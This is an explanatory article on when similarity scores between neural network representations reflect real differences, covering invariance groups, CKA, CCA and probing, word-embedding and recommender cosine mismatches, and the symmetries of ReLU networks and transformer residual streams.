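# When Do Similarity Scores Between Neural Networks Reflect Real Differences? Invariance Mismatch Between Training and Evaluation

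## What does it mean to compare the insides of two neural networks?

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into a new list. The outputs of the layers before the last one are the network's internal activations. Researchers compare these activations to find out whether two networks work the same way inside, and they usually summarize the comparison in one number, called a similarity score. Many such scores exist, and they often disagree, partly because the same computation can run on activations that look very different. A low score may therefore come from a real difference between two networks, or only from different ways of representing the same computation.

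A similarity score compares *representations*, which are matrices of neuron activations. To obtain one, a researcher feeds n inputs, such as images or sentences, into a network and records the activations at some layer in an n × d matrix, with one row per input and one column for each of the layer's d neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) starts from this definition and reviews more than thirty measures that build on it. Both networks must receive the same inputs in the same order, so that row 12 of both matrices corresponds to the same input. The columns have no such pairing, and the two layers may have different numbers of neurons.

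Some people compare the insides of networks to learn whether two training runs of the same design learn the same features. Others want to know which layers fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) has changed. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used a similarity score for this and found the largest changes in the later layers. There is also a practical reason to compare models, since a detector that works on one model's activations would be more useful if it also worked on another's.

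### Why neuron 5 need not match neuron 5

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If we swap neurons 5 and 9 in a hidden layer of a trained network, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights along with it, every output stays the same, but two columns of the representation matrix change places. Subtracting one representation matrix from another of the same size is therefore not a valid way to compare them, because the result depends on how the neurons happen to be ordered.

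*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the algebra in one line. Let a two-layer network compute W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ applies the same nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons, and Pᵀ the matrix that puts them back. Then

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The neurons in a layer of ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and random initialisation makes each equally likely. Two training runs that learned exactly the same features would almost surely assign them to neurons in a different order.

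*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) examines how much of the difference between real networks is just a reordering of neurons. The researchers trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points, and all four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 percent accuracy. For each neuron in one copy, they looked for the neuron in another copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Reordering therefore explains much of the difference, but some neurons had no close match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may divide the same job among different numbers of neurons. For example, one network might use six neurons to cover the variation among human faces where another uses five. Information held by single neurons in one network would then be held by mixtures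 of neurons in the other, and no reordering could line them up.

### Rotations, stretches and invariance groups

Mixtures of neurons are easiest to picture in two dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two inputs produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Drawn as arrows from the origin, these form a right angle, and their tips are 2 units apart. Rotating both arrows by a quarter turn moves them to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) without changing the angle or the distance. Stretching the first neuron's original activations by a factor of 3 instead gives (3, 1) and (−3, 1), which widens the angle to about 143 degrees and puts the tips 6 units apart.

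The next layer can undo either change if it forms weighted sums of the two neurons. Dividing its weights on the first neuron by 3 cancels the stretch, and a quarter turn of the weights cancels the rotation. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a small network for handwritten digits. The experimenters multiplied the hidden activations by an invertible matrix and the final weights by its inverse. The predictions stayed identical up to rounding, but the cosine similarities between hidden states (a measure of the angles between them) changed substantially.

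A change of this kind is a *function-preserving change*. It alters a network's internals, but other weights compensate for it, so every output stays the same. The *solution set* contains all the representations that fit the training objective equally well. When the objective depends only on the network's outputs, a function-preserving change always gives another representation in the solution set. The set can also include representations from networks with different outputs, since two networks may reach the same loss while making different mistakes.

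Mathematicians sort such transformations into groups. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a group as a collection in which applying two members in succession gives another member, doing nothing is a member, and every member can be undone by a member. Four groups matter most here.

| Group | Effect on the n × d matrix | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
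|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | Reorder the columns | Same | Same |
| Orthogonal maps, O(d) | Rotate or reflect the rows | Same | Same |
| Isotropic scaling | Multiply every entry by one positive number | All grow or shrink by that factor | Same |
| Invertible linear maps, GL(d) | Apply any reversible mix of rotation, stretching and shearing | Usually change | Usually change |

Every permutation is an orthogonal map, and GL(d) contains all the others. Adding the same vector to every row is also harmless in many settings, and most scores remove this shift by first subtracting each column's average.

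The *invariance group* of a quantity is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged. A training loss and a similarity score each have an invariance group, and the two groups can differ. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) showed in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that they often do differ for vectors that represent words, so solutions that are equally good by the training loss can get different scores.

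### The main tools

One family of scores avoids matching neurons across networks by comparing each network's responses to different inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers can't match individual cells across brains. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the procedure. The researcher records the activity pattern for each stimulus, calculates how dissimilar each pair of patterns is, and enters the results in a table with one row and one column per stimulus. Two systems given the same stimuli yield tables of the same size, and the score is the correlation between them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. Like RSA, CKA builds a table for each network, but the entries are similarities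 between inputs. The score measures how well the two tables match, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other scores align the two representations before comparing them. Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining gap. Rotating a representation therefore leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it unevenly does not. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted mix of neurons in each network such that the two mixes are as correlated as possible across the inputs. It then finds a second pair of mixes, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and the score is an average of the correlations. Since the weights can take any values, plain CCA gives the same result after any map in GL(d), including an uneven stretch.

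The remaining two tools, linear probes and steering vectors, need a task. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on frozen activations to test whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a review is positive. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the tool, probes on deeper layers separated the classes better. A probe trained on one model can't be used directly on another, because the two layers differ in width and coordinates, but it can be transferred if a linear map translates between them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted such maps on neutral text between three language models from different families. The transferred probes achieved 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering vectors, which researchers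 add to the activations to change what a model does, have transferred less consistently. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that switch the language of a reply worked well for some languages and poorly for others when moved from a smaller Gemma model to a larger one.

Stitching joins the front of one network to the back of another. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) froze both parts, trained a small layer between them, and measured how much the error rose compared with the intact network. Without this layer, stitching would fail even for two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. The layer has to stay small because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the front of an untrained network, and the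 error rose sharply.

A successful stitch is still weaker evidence than it looks. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that small image networks could be stitched with high accuracy even when the back received activations from a much later layer than the one it normally follows. They suspect the small stitching layer produces other activations that happen to work, rather than reproducing the ones the back normally receives.

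### Same outputs or same internals

Two networks are *functionally similar* when they give similar outputs, and *representationally similar* when their internal activations match. Outputs are much easier to compare. Column 3 of a classifier's output means "cat" in both networks, so no one has to choose an invariance group. A score that ignored column order would be useless here because it would rate a network that puts all its probability on "cat" as identical to one that puts it all on "dog".

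Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. But similar outputs do not guarantee similar representations. They may not guarantee similar behaviour on other inputs either, since two networks can agree on easy test images and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

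In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove a version of this in terms of information. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the right answer, and representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input. Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input. The converse is false because two networks can both name the animal in a photograph even if one discards the background and the other keeps it.

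This first definition deliberately leaves out geometry. The stretch from (1, 1) to (3, 1) loses no information, so the two representations count as the same, even though they can differ under a score based on angles or distances. "Representational similarity" therefore means different things for different scores, and a claim that two networks have similar internals is incomplete without the name of the score.

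### Scores that are too strict and scores that are too lenient

A similarity score is *too strict* if it responds to function-preserving changes, because it can then show differences that don't exist. It is *too lenient* if it doesn't respond to changes that affect how the network works, and so can miss real differences.

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, gives a clear case of the first fault in a different kind of measurement from the scores above. He argues that a statistic can be read as a property of what a model computes only if it stays the same under every function-preserving change of coordinates. He tested a method that decides how many main directions of variation to keep in a set of activations by comparing them with randomly shuffled copies. In a controlled comparison across five language models, changing the coordinates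 without changing the models' functions altered the chosen number for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. In the full pipeline, yes-or-no decisions that depended on the method flipped at a median rate of 26 percent. Repeating the shuffling with a new random seed flipped none of 1,200 decisions.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, looked for both faults in the standard scores. They compared copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random seed. Under a weighted variant of CCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. The score therefore seems too strict, but this isn't proof, because changing the seed doesn't preserve the network's function exactly and slightly alters its accuracy.

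To test for the second fault, they deleted directions of variation from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and recorded when each score changed more than it does with a new random seed. CKA did so only after 97 percent of the directions were gone, when the accuracy of a sentiment probe had already fallen from 80 to 63 percent (guessing gives 50). Procrustes distance did so at about 85 percent, with the probe at 70, and the CCA variant at about 55 percent, with the probe at 75. A probe measures what an outside classifier can extract, and the network may not use all of it, but 17 points is a large drop for a similarity score not to detect.

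The larger a score's invariance group, the fewer differences it can detect, and past some point it detects too few. Kornblith and colleagues proved an extreme case of this for scores that are invariant to every map in GL(d). If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, the score is the same for all representations of full rank (those in which no input's row is a weighted sum of the others), whatever the networks have learned. A researcher comparing layers of 768 neurons on 500 sentences would learn almost nothing from such a score.

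A single measure can have both faults. CKA changes when a layer's activations are stretched unevenly, even if the next layer could undo the stretch, and in BERT it barely changed when most of a layer's directions were removed.

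## How can an arbitrary choice of solution create a performance gap?

A word embedding is a representation that gives each word in a vocabulary a vector of d numbers. Researchers fit embeddings to a large body of text and then score them on small tests of word meaning. Fitting and scoring use different formulas, which have different invariance groups. Carrington and colleagues worked out how large this mismatch is and how much it can change the scores of two well-known embeddings.

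### What the training objective leaves open

Latent semantic analysis (LSA), the oldest of the methods they discuss, starts from a table X of word counts, with one row per document and one column per word. It looks for two smaller matrices whose product UV is as close to X as possible. U has a row of d numbers for each document, and V has a column of d numbers for each word. V is the embedding. (It is turned on its side compared with the representation matrices above, which have one row per input.)

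Carrington and colleagues write the objective as f(X, UV) to show that U and V enter only through their product. For any invertible d × d matrix C,

f(X, UV) = f(X, UC⁻¹CV),

because C⁻¹ and C cancel. CV therefore fits the text exactly as well as V does, and the solution set contains CV for every C in GL(d). The same holds for word2vec and GloVe, two widely used embedding methods from the 2010s. Their objectives look quite different from LSA's, but the word vectors and context vectors again enter only through their dot products, which are the entries of UV.

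This freedom can greatly change the geometry of an embedding. *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification* (Mu, Yang and Zheng, 2018) gives an example with three words at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). An invertible map moves them to (0.75, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375). The angle between the first two words falls from 90 degrees to about 7, but the value of word2vec's objective stays the same.

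### What the tests depend on

Researchers usually test an embedding on a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. *Non-identifiability of word embeddings, and connections to shape analysis* (Preston, Carrington and Bharath, 2019), a talk on the same work, gives typical ratings of 9.2 for "smart" and "intelligent" and 1.58 for "old" and "new". The embedding's rating of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two words' vectors. The test score, g, is the correlation between the human ratings and the cosines, using either their values (Pearson) or their ranks (Spearman).

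Analogy tests also use cosines. To complete "Paris is to France as Madrid is to …", the tester adds each candidate word's cosines with "France" and "Madrid", subtracts its cosine with "Paris", and picks the word with the highest total. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve every cosine, so they can't affect either kind of test, but other invertible maps generally can.

A standard result about matrices, the QR decomposition, gives the size of the mismatch. Every invertible C can be written in exactly one way as C = QR, where Q is orthogonal and R is upper triangular (zero below the diagonal) with positive numbers on the diagonal. Applying C to the embedding means applying R first and then Q. Since Q changes no cosine, any effect on the test must come from R. R has d entries on its diagonal and d(d − 1)/2 above it, which makes d(d + 1)/2 in total. One of these degrees of freedom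 is the overall scale, which the cosines ignore, and that leaves

d(d + 1)/2 − 1.

For d = 2 there are 2 free numbers, one for stretching one axis relative to the other and one for shearing. For d = 300, a common size for word embeddings, there are 45,149. The test score can depend on all of these numbers, even though the objective doesn't determine any of them. WordSim-353, one of the tests that Carrington and colleagues used, has only 353 word pairs.

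### A stretch that changes the nearest word

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding contains "coffee", "tea" and "mug", and we multiply the first coordinate of every word by 3.

| Word | Before | Cosine with "coffee" | After | Cosine with "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (1, 1) | 1 | (3, 1) | 1 |
| tea | (1, 2) | 0.949 | (3, 2) | 0.965 |
| mug | (3, 1) | 0.894 | (9, 1) | 0.978 |

The nearest word to "coffee" is "tea" before the stretch and "mug" afterwards. If human raters put coffee closer to tea than to mug, only the original embedding gets this comparison right.

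The objective has the same value for both embeddings, because rescaling the context vectors cancels the stretch. Suppose the context "kitchen" has the vector (3, 2). Its dot products with the three original word vectors are 5, 7 and 11. Dividing its first coordinate by 3 gives (1, 2), and the dot products with the stretched word vectors are again 5, 7 and 11.

Hidden layers behave the same way. In the digit-network experiment described earlier, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the function-preserving change. The average overlap was 0.72, where 1 means identical lists. This corresponds to replacing between one and two of the ten neighbours.

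### How far the scores move

Users of LSA had been choosing among equivalent solutions for years. The standard method factors X approximately as AΣBᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strengths of the d main directions in the data. The simplest embedding is V = ΣBᵀ, but practitioners found that V = Σ^(1−α)Bᵀ often scored better and tuned the exponent α. Carrington and colleagues point out that the rest of Σ moves into U, so the product stays the same and every α fits equally well. Tuning α therefore selects a solution by its test score, from only a one-dimensional curve within the solution set. That curve isn't special, since results on WordSim-353 were about as good when Carrington and colleagues replaced Σ in this scaling with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, or with random numbers.

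Carrington and colleagues then tested published 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe and word2vec. They multiplied each embedding by 1,000 random diagonal matrices and 1,000 random upper triangular ones, and scored every result on WordSim-353 and a second test, SimLex-999. The scores varied substantially, and they varied more with the diagonal matrices. They suspect that a diagonal entry close to zero practically deletes a coordinate.

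The last experiment used a numerical search for the 300 diagonal entries that gave the best test score. On WordSim-353, this raised GloVe's Spearman correlation from 0.601 to 0.679 and word2vec's from 0.700 to 0.797. GloVe gained 0.078, most of the 0.099 by which it had trailed word2vec, but its fit to the text did not improve.

### Two gaps, only one of which closed

Carrington and colleagues also scored both embeddings under the constraint VVᵀ = I, which makes the word vectors as a set spread equally in every direction. The gaps in this table are word2vec's Spearman correlation minus GloVe's.

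| Solution | WordSim-353: GloVe | word2vec | Gap | SimLex-999: GloVe | word2vec | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.601 | 0.700 | 0.099 | 0.371 | 0.441 | 0.070 |
| With VVᵀ = I | 0.641 | 0.645 | 0.004 | 0.402 | 0.475 | 0.073 |
| Best diagonal rescaling found | 0.679 | 0.797 | 0.118 | 0.560 | 0.583 | 0.023 |

On WordSim-353, the constraint raised GloVe's score and lowered word2vec's, which almost closed the gap. With Pearson correlation the order reversed, from a word2vec lead of 0.652 to 0.603 before the constraint to a GloVe lead of 0.637 to 0.588 after it. So the gap on WordSim-353 depended on the coordinates the two embeddings happened to have. The same change of coordinates left the gap on SimLex-999 near 0.07, because both embeddings improved by about the same amount.

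We can't take 0.004 as the true gap on WordSim-353. The constraint is a mathematically natural way to pick one solution, but Carrington and colleagues warn that this solution may not be a good one for the test. The constraint gives weak directions as much weight as strong ones, which may have hurt word2vec here.

Some changes of coordinates can also alter the SimLex-999 gap. *Uncovering divergent linguistic information in word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2018) applied a family of linear maps with a single adjustable exponent, which strengthens or weakens an embedding's main directions relative to the others. The paper tested published vectors from word2vec, fastText (an extension of word2vec that also uses parts of words) and a version of GloVe trained on much more text. On SimLex-999, fastText started at 0.505, word2vec at 0.442 and GloVe at 0.407. With the best exponent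 for each, fastText and GloVe both reached about 0.515 and word2vec reached 0.478. This removed fastText's lead of almost 0.10 over GloVe and put GloVe ahead of word2vec.

With an exponent of −0.5, these maps give the constraint above, VVᵀ = I, up to a rotation. The best exponents on SimLex-999 were −0.85 for GloVe, −0.70 for word2vec and −0.25 for fastText, so no single exponent was best for all three. Imposing the same constraint on every embedding can still favour some over others.

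### How strong is the case against the published gap?

The tuned rescalings are the weakest evidence because Carrington and colleagues chose the 300 diagonal entries on the same word pairs they used for scoring, so some of the improvement must be overfitting. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper wrote that tuning on the test data would be "a critical problem". That objection is right if the aim is to build a better embedding. But Carrington and colleagues wanted only to show that equally well-fitting solutions can score very differently, and a single high-scoring solution is enough for that, however they found it. Artetxe and colleagues also picked their exponents on the test data, but they chose one number from 41 candidates, which leaves much less room for overfitting.

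A separate problem with comparing GloVe and word2vec is that they were trained on different texts. The word2vec vectors come from about 100 billion words of Google News, and the GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and a collection of newswire. No row of the table isolates the effect of the training method, so the gap that remains on SimLex-999 could come from the method or the text. The tests are also small. With 353 pairs, a correlation of 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so a gap of 0.004 is consistent with no difference or a modest lead for either embedding. Neither problem affects the comparisons within one embedding, where the text and word pairs stay the same and only C changes.

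GloVe's original vectors scored near the top of the distribution produced by the random maps, although some maps did better. If training had picked a solution the way the experimenters drew their matrices, such a high score would have been unlikely. The spread over random draws therefore shows how much the score can vary within the solution set, but it probably overstates how much the score varies between real training runs. Another NeurIPS reviewer similarly objected that ordinary training treats word vectors and context vectors alike, which already steers it away from badly stretched solutions, and so doubted that the problem had seriously damaged any established result. *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings* (Yin, 2018) gives an example in which two word2vec runs on the same text differed by little more than a rotation.

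I don't think this objection removes the problem, because a choice can be consistent without being fixed by the objective. GloVe may produce much the same coordinates on every run while word2vec produces different ones each time. The gap between them would then be reproducible, but it could still come from coordinates that neither objective determines.

 The exponents that Artetxe and colleagues found point this way, since GloVe needed a much larger correction than fastText before the two drew level.

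How much the choice hurts performance also depends on how the vectors are used. Artetxe and colleagues rated sentence similarity with two systems, one that compares average word vectors by cosine and one that feeds the vectors into a trained neural network. An exponent of 0.5, which exaggerates the main directions, lowered GloVe's score by 18.2 points in the first system and 3.7 in the second. The trained network starts with a linear layer, which can learn to undo most of the change.

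### Two remedies

Carrington and colleagues propose either to constrain the fit until only harmless freedom remains, or to treat C as something to learn from data.

The constraint VVᵀ = I does the first. It doesn't worsen the fit, because any solution V can be multiplied by a suitable C to satisfy it, and U can be adjusted to compensate. If both V and CV satisfy the constraint, then I = CVVᵀCᵀ = CCᵀ, so C is orthogonal and every cosine stays the same. Further conditions on U can make the solution unique, but they aren't necessary for a test based on cosines.

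Mu and colleagues get the same result by adding a penalty to word2vec's objective, the sum of the squared entries of both matrices, equally weighted. Stretching a coordinate of the word vectors by s shrinks the matching coordinate of the context vectors by the same factor, and the sum of the two squared sizes is smallest at only one value of s. They prove that, when both matrices have full rank, only orthogonal maps turn one optimal solution into another. On 19,544 analogy questions, the best penalty raised accuracy from 67.7 to 69.1 percent for 300-dimensional vectors. This small gain may not come entirely from the better choice of coordinates, because the penalty also changes which product UV fits best.

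A constraint that makes a solution unique does not necessarily make it meaningful. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) removes all d × d degrees of freedom by fixing d of the context vectors. The parameters of two fits can then be compared directly, but fixing those vectors at different values would change the cosines between words.

The second remedy is to choose the coordinates using human ratings, since the text alone can't determine them. The researcher tunes C on some word pairs and scores the result on others (cross-validation). With 45,149 degrees of freedom and only a few hundred pairs, the search has to stay within a small family of maps, such as powers of one diagonal matrix. The result is a partly supervised embedding, so a fair comparison would tune every competing embedding the same way. Preston and colleagues argue that much published work is already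 supervised in this sense, because researchers pick hyperparameters, or the best of several runs, by their test scores.

### The same problem in recommender systems

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the mismatch in models that recommend products or films. Here X records which users chose which items, and the model approximates it by XABᵀ, where each row of B is the vector of one item. Engineers often use the cosine between two rows of B to measure how alike the items are. Steck and colleagues compared two common training objectives, which differ only in the penalty that discourages large weights:

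1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first depends on A and B only through the product ABᵀ. Multiplying the columns of A by arbitrary non-zero numbers and dividing the columns of B by the same numbers therefore changes the cosines between items but not the predictions or the penalty. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, while another gives quite different similarities.

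The second objective penalises the two matrices separately, so shrinking one and enlarging the other changes the total penalty. Only rotations and reflections remain free, and these don't change cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are also good measures of similarity. They note that in earlier work the first objective gave better predictions on held-out data, so an engineer who chooses a model by its predictions may end up with the one whose cosines are arbitrary.

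They illustrated this on simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three reasonable rescalings of one model trained with the first objective gave visibly different patterns of similarity between items, and the second objective gave another. Two ways to avoid the problem are to compare items or users through the product XABᵀ, which no rescaling affects, and to train on cosines from the start. Bouhsine (2026) develops the second idea in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* and argues that the problem comes from the objective, not the cosine. If training holds every item vector at length 1, an uneven stretch generally breaks that constraint, so the result is no longer an allowed solution. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed their directions.

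### The general form

The same argument applies beyond words and films. Suppose some transformation T belongs to the invariance group of the training objective but not to that of the score. Then for some representations V, V and TV fit equally well but get different scores, so the fit does not determine the score. For other V, T may leave the score unchanged. For example, if all the word vectors lie along the coordinate axes, stretching the axes changes no cosine.

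A score that compares two networks must meet the condition for each network separately, because each has its own arbitrary coordinates. Applying the same rotation to both is a much weaker test than rotating only one.

The transformations need not be linear maps of the activations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each responds most strongly to its own preferred direction, and the four preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. If all four turn by the same angle φ, an adjusted linear readout still recovers the encoded direction perfectly. But the dot product between the responses to two perpendicular directions is sin φ cos φ, which rises from 0 to ½ as φ goes from 0 to 45 degrees. Rotating the activations would leave every dot product unchanged, but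 turning the preferred directions does not rotate the activations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth add that this sensitivity may be a fault or an advantage, depending on what the researcher wants to know.

The fit can determine the score only if one group contains the other, but containment is not sufficient. Two training runs can reach the same loss with different products UV, in which case no choice of C turns one solution into the other. A score with the right invariances can still differ between these solutions, and that difference does not come from the choice of coordinates.

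## Which internal changes leave a network's outputs the same?

Word embeddings have an unusually large solution set because the objective multiplies two matrices together directly. Most neural networks apply a nonlinear step between one weight matrix and the next, so many of the maps in GL(d) no longer leave the outputs unchanged. The maps that still do depend on the nonlinear step, so each kind of layer has its own invariance group.

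### Linear layers

A network without nonlinear steps behaves just like an embedding. If the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is W₂h, the same cancellation lets us replace h with Qh for any invertible matrix Q:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

If the first layer also adds a bias b₁, replacing it with Qb₁ keeps the cancellation exact.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that these maps produce every solution only when the network has as many inputs as outputs and the task has full rank, meaning that it uses every input and output. Otherwise, the solution set also contains networks that no choice of Q can produce.

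### ReLU and other activation functions

Most image classifiers apply ReLU after each layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, looked for the invertible matrices A that can pass through such a step σ. A matrix passes if it has a partner B with σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z, because then

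W₂B⁻¹σ(AW₁x) = W₂B⁻¹Bσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

We can rescale a ReLU neuron by any positive factor without changing the network's outputs. Since ReLU(3z) = 3 ReLU(z), we can triple the neuron's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights by 3. A negative factor doesn't work, because it makes the neuron active on exactly the inputs where it used to be inactive.

A rotation also fails. Suppose two inputs produce the values (1, −1) and (1, −2) just before the ReLU. Both become (1, 0), so every later layer gives the same output for both inputs. If we rotate the original values by a quarter turn before applying the ReLU, they become (1, 1) and (2, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. No matrix B can map (1, 0) to both (1, 1) and (2, 1).

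Godfrey and colleagues prove that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) holds for all z only if A permutes neurons and rescales them by positive factors. Suppose that A mixes two neurons, so that a new neuron receives a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ with both weights non-zero. When z₁ is positive, the right side changes with z₁ at a fixed rate, given by an entry of B. The left side changes at rate a₁ when the sum is positive and doesn't change when the sum is negative, and changing z₂ can switch the sum's sign. The two sides therefore disagree for some z, so each row of A can have only one non-zero entry. Since A is invertible, these entries lie in different columns.

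The allowed maps depend on the activation function. Leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of each negative value through, has the same group as ReLU. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, allows only permutations because it curves near zero. For tanh, Zhao and colleagues list permutations and sign flips, which work because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Godfrey and colleagues tested the ReLU result on a small image classifier. They multiplied one layer's weights by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for 50 more passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy when the matrix was a permutation with positive rescaling than when it was a rotation.

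They also stitched together image classifiers trained with different random seeds, using a stitching layer that could only permute and rescale neurons. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percent, though an unrestricted linear layer reduced it less. The symmetries of ReLU therefore explain much but not all of the difference between separately trained networks.

### Changes that no invertible matrix describes

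Some changes, for example duplicating a neuron, preserve a network's function but are not invertible maps of the activations. If a neuron has outgoing weights w, we can replace it with two copies whose outgoing weights add up to w. Every squared distance between two inputs' activations then counts that neuron's column twice, which has the same effect as stretching the column by √2. Duplication can therefore change distances in this way even in a GELU layer, where stretching the column itself would not generally preserve the outputs.

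If a layer's width is fixed, duplicating a neuron requires a spare one. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero is spare, and its activations can be anything. They might copy another neuron's activations, encode the brightness of the background, or be useless for any task. The same is true of any direction in the activations (a weighted sum of neurons) that has no effect on the next layer.

Gaps in the training data can also leave some weights free to take any value. If the top-left pixel is black in every training image, the weights on that pixel always multiply zero, so they affect neither the activations nor the loss. They do affect the activations on a new image where that pixel is bright, so changing them preserves the network's outputs only on the training data.

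Braun and colleagues' formula for all the optimal weights of a two-layer linear network contains free terms of this kind. One term covers input directions absent from the data, and another covers hidden directions that no training input produces. A third covers inputs that vary in the data but are irrelevant to the task. The first layer can pass these to the hidden layer as long as the second layer can cancel them. Changing this third term changes the hidden activations on the training data itself.

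Finally, the weights of a particular network may allow more changes than its activation function guarantees. Suppose a ReLU layer outputs two nonnegative numbers, a and b. The next ReLU layer copies them, and the network outputs 2a + 5b. If the second layer instead computes (a + b, b), the network can produce the same output as 2(a + b) + 3b. This change to the second layer's activations is a shear, which is neither a permutation nor a rescaling. It works here because the values reaching the second ReLU are never negative, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged.

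Zhao and colleagues call such cases hidden symmetries. For tanh networks, mathematicians have proved that permutations and sign flips are the only symmetries under certain conditions. No one has proved an equally general result for ReLU networks, and experiments reviewed by Zhao and colleagues found that hidden symmetries are more common in deeper networks and less common in wider ones.

### The residual stream of a transformer

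Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens and keep a vector of d numbers for each token. Each block computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the *residual stream*. Because all blocks add to the same total, a change of coordinates has to be the same throughout the network.

Many models apply RMSNorm to a vector x before a block uses it. RMSNorm divides x by the root mean square of its coordinates, which gives every vector the length √d, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. N(x) denotes the division alone, and γ denotes the list of gains. Vectors are rows here, as in the representation matrix, so weight matrices multiply from the right.

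A rotation or reflection G changes no lengths, so N(xG) = N(x)G. The gains get in the way because they stretch the coordinates by different amounts. But a weight matrix W always follows, and

N(x) diag(γ) W = N(x) (diag(γ)W),

so we can set all the gains to 1 and use diag(γ)W as the new weight matrix. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, then change coordinates as follows, where g is any positive number:

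1. Multiply the token embeddings, and every weight matrix whose result goes into the stream, by gG on the right.
2. Multiply every weight matrix that takes its input from the stream by Gᵀ on the left.

Each stream vector x becomes gxG. The normalization removes g and gives N(x)G, and Gᵀ then cancels G. Every block therefore computes what it did before, except that its update comes out multiplied by gG, like the stream it joins. The outputs stay the same. (Most implementations add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, which makes the cancellation of g very slightly inexact.)

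A weight matrix applied after N cannot undo an uneven stretch applied before it, because the stretch changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors. In two dimensions, N sends (1, 0) to (1.41, 0), (0, 1) to (0, 1.41), and (1, 1) to itself. Suppose we triple the first coordinate of every vector before applying N. The first two results stay the same, so a matrix that undid the stretch would have to leave both unchanged, and only the identity matrix does. But the third vector becomes (3, 1), which N sends to (1.34, 0.45), and the identity matrix does not turn that back into (1, 1).

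*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also uses rectangular versions of G to place a model's residual stream inside a wider one without changing the model's function. Two models of different widths can therefore have exactly the same angles between their vectors.

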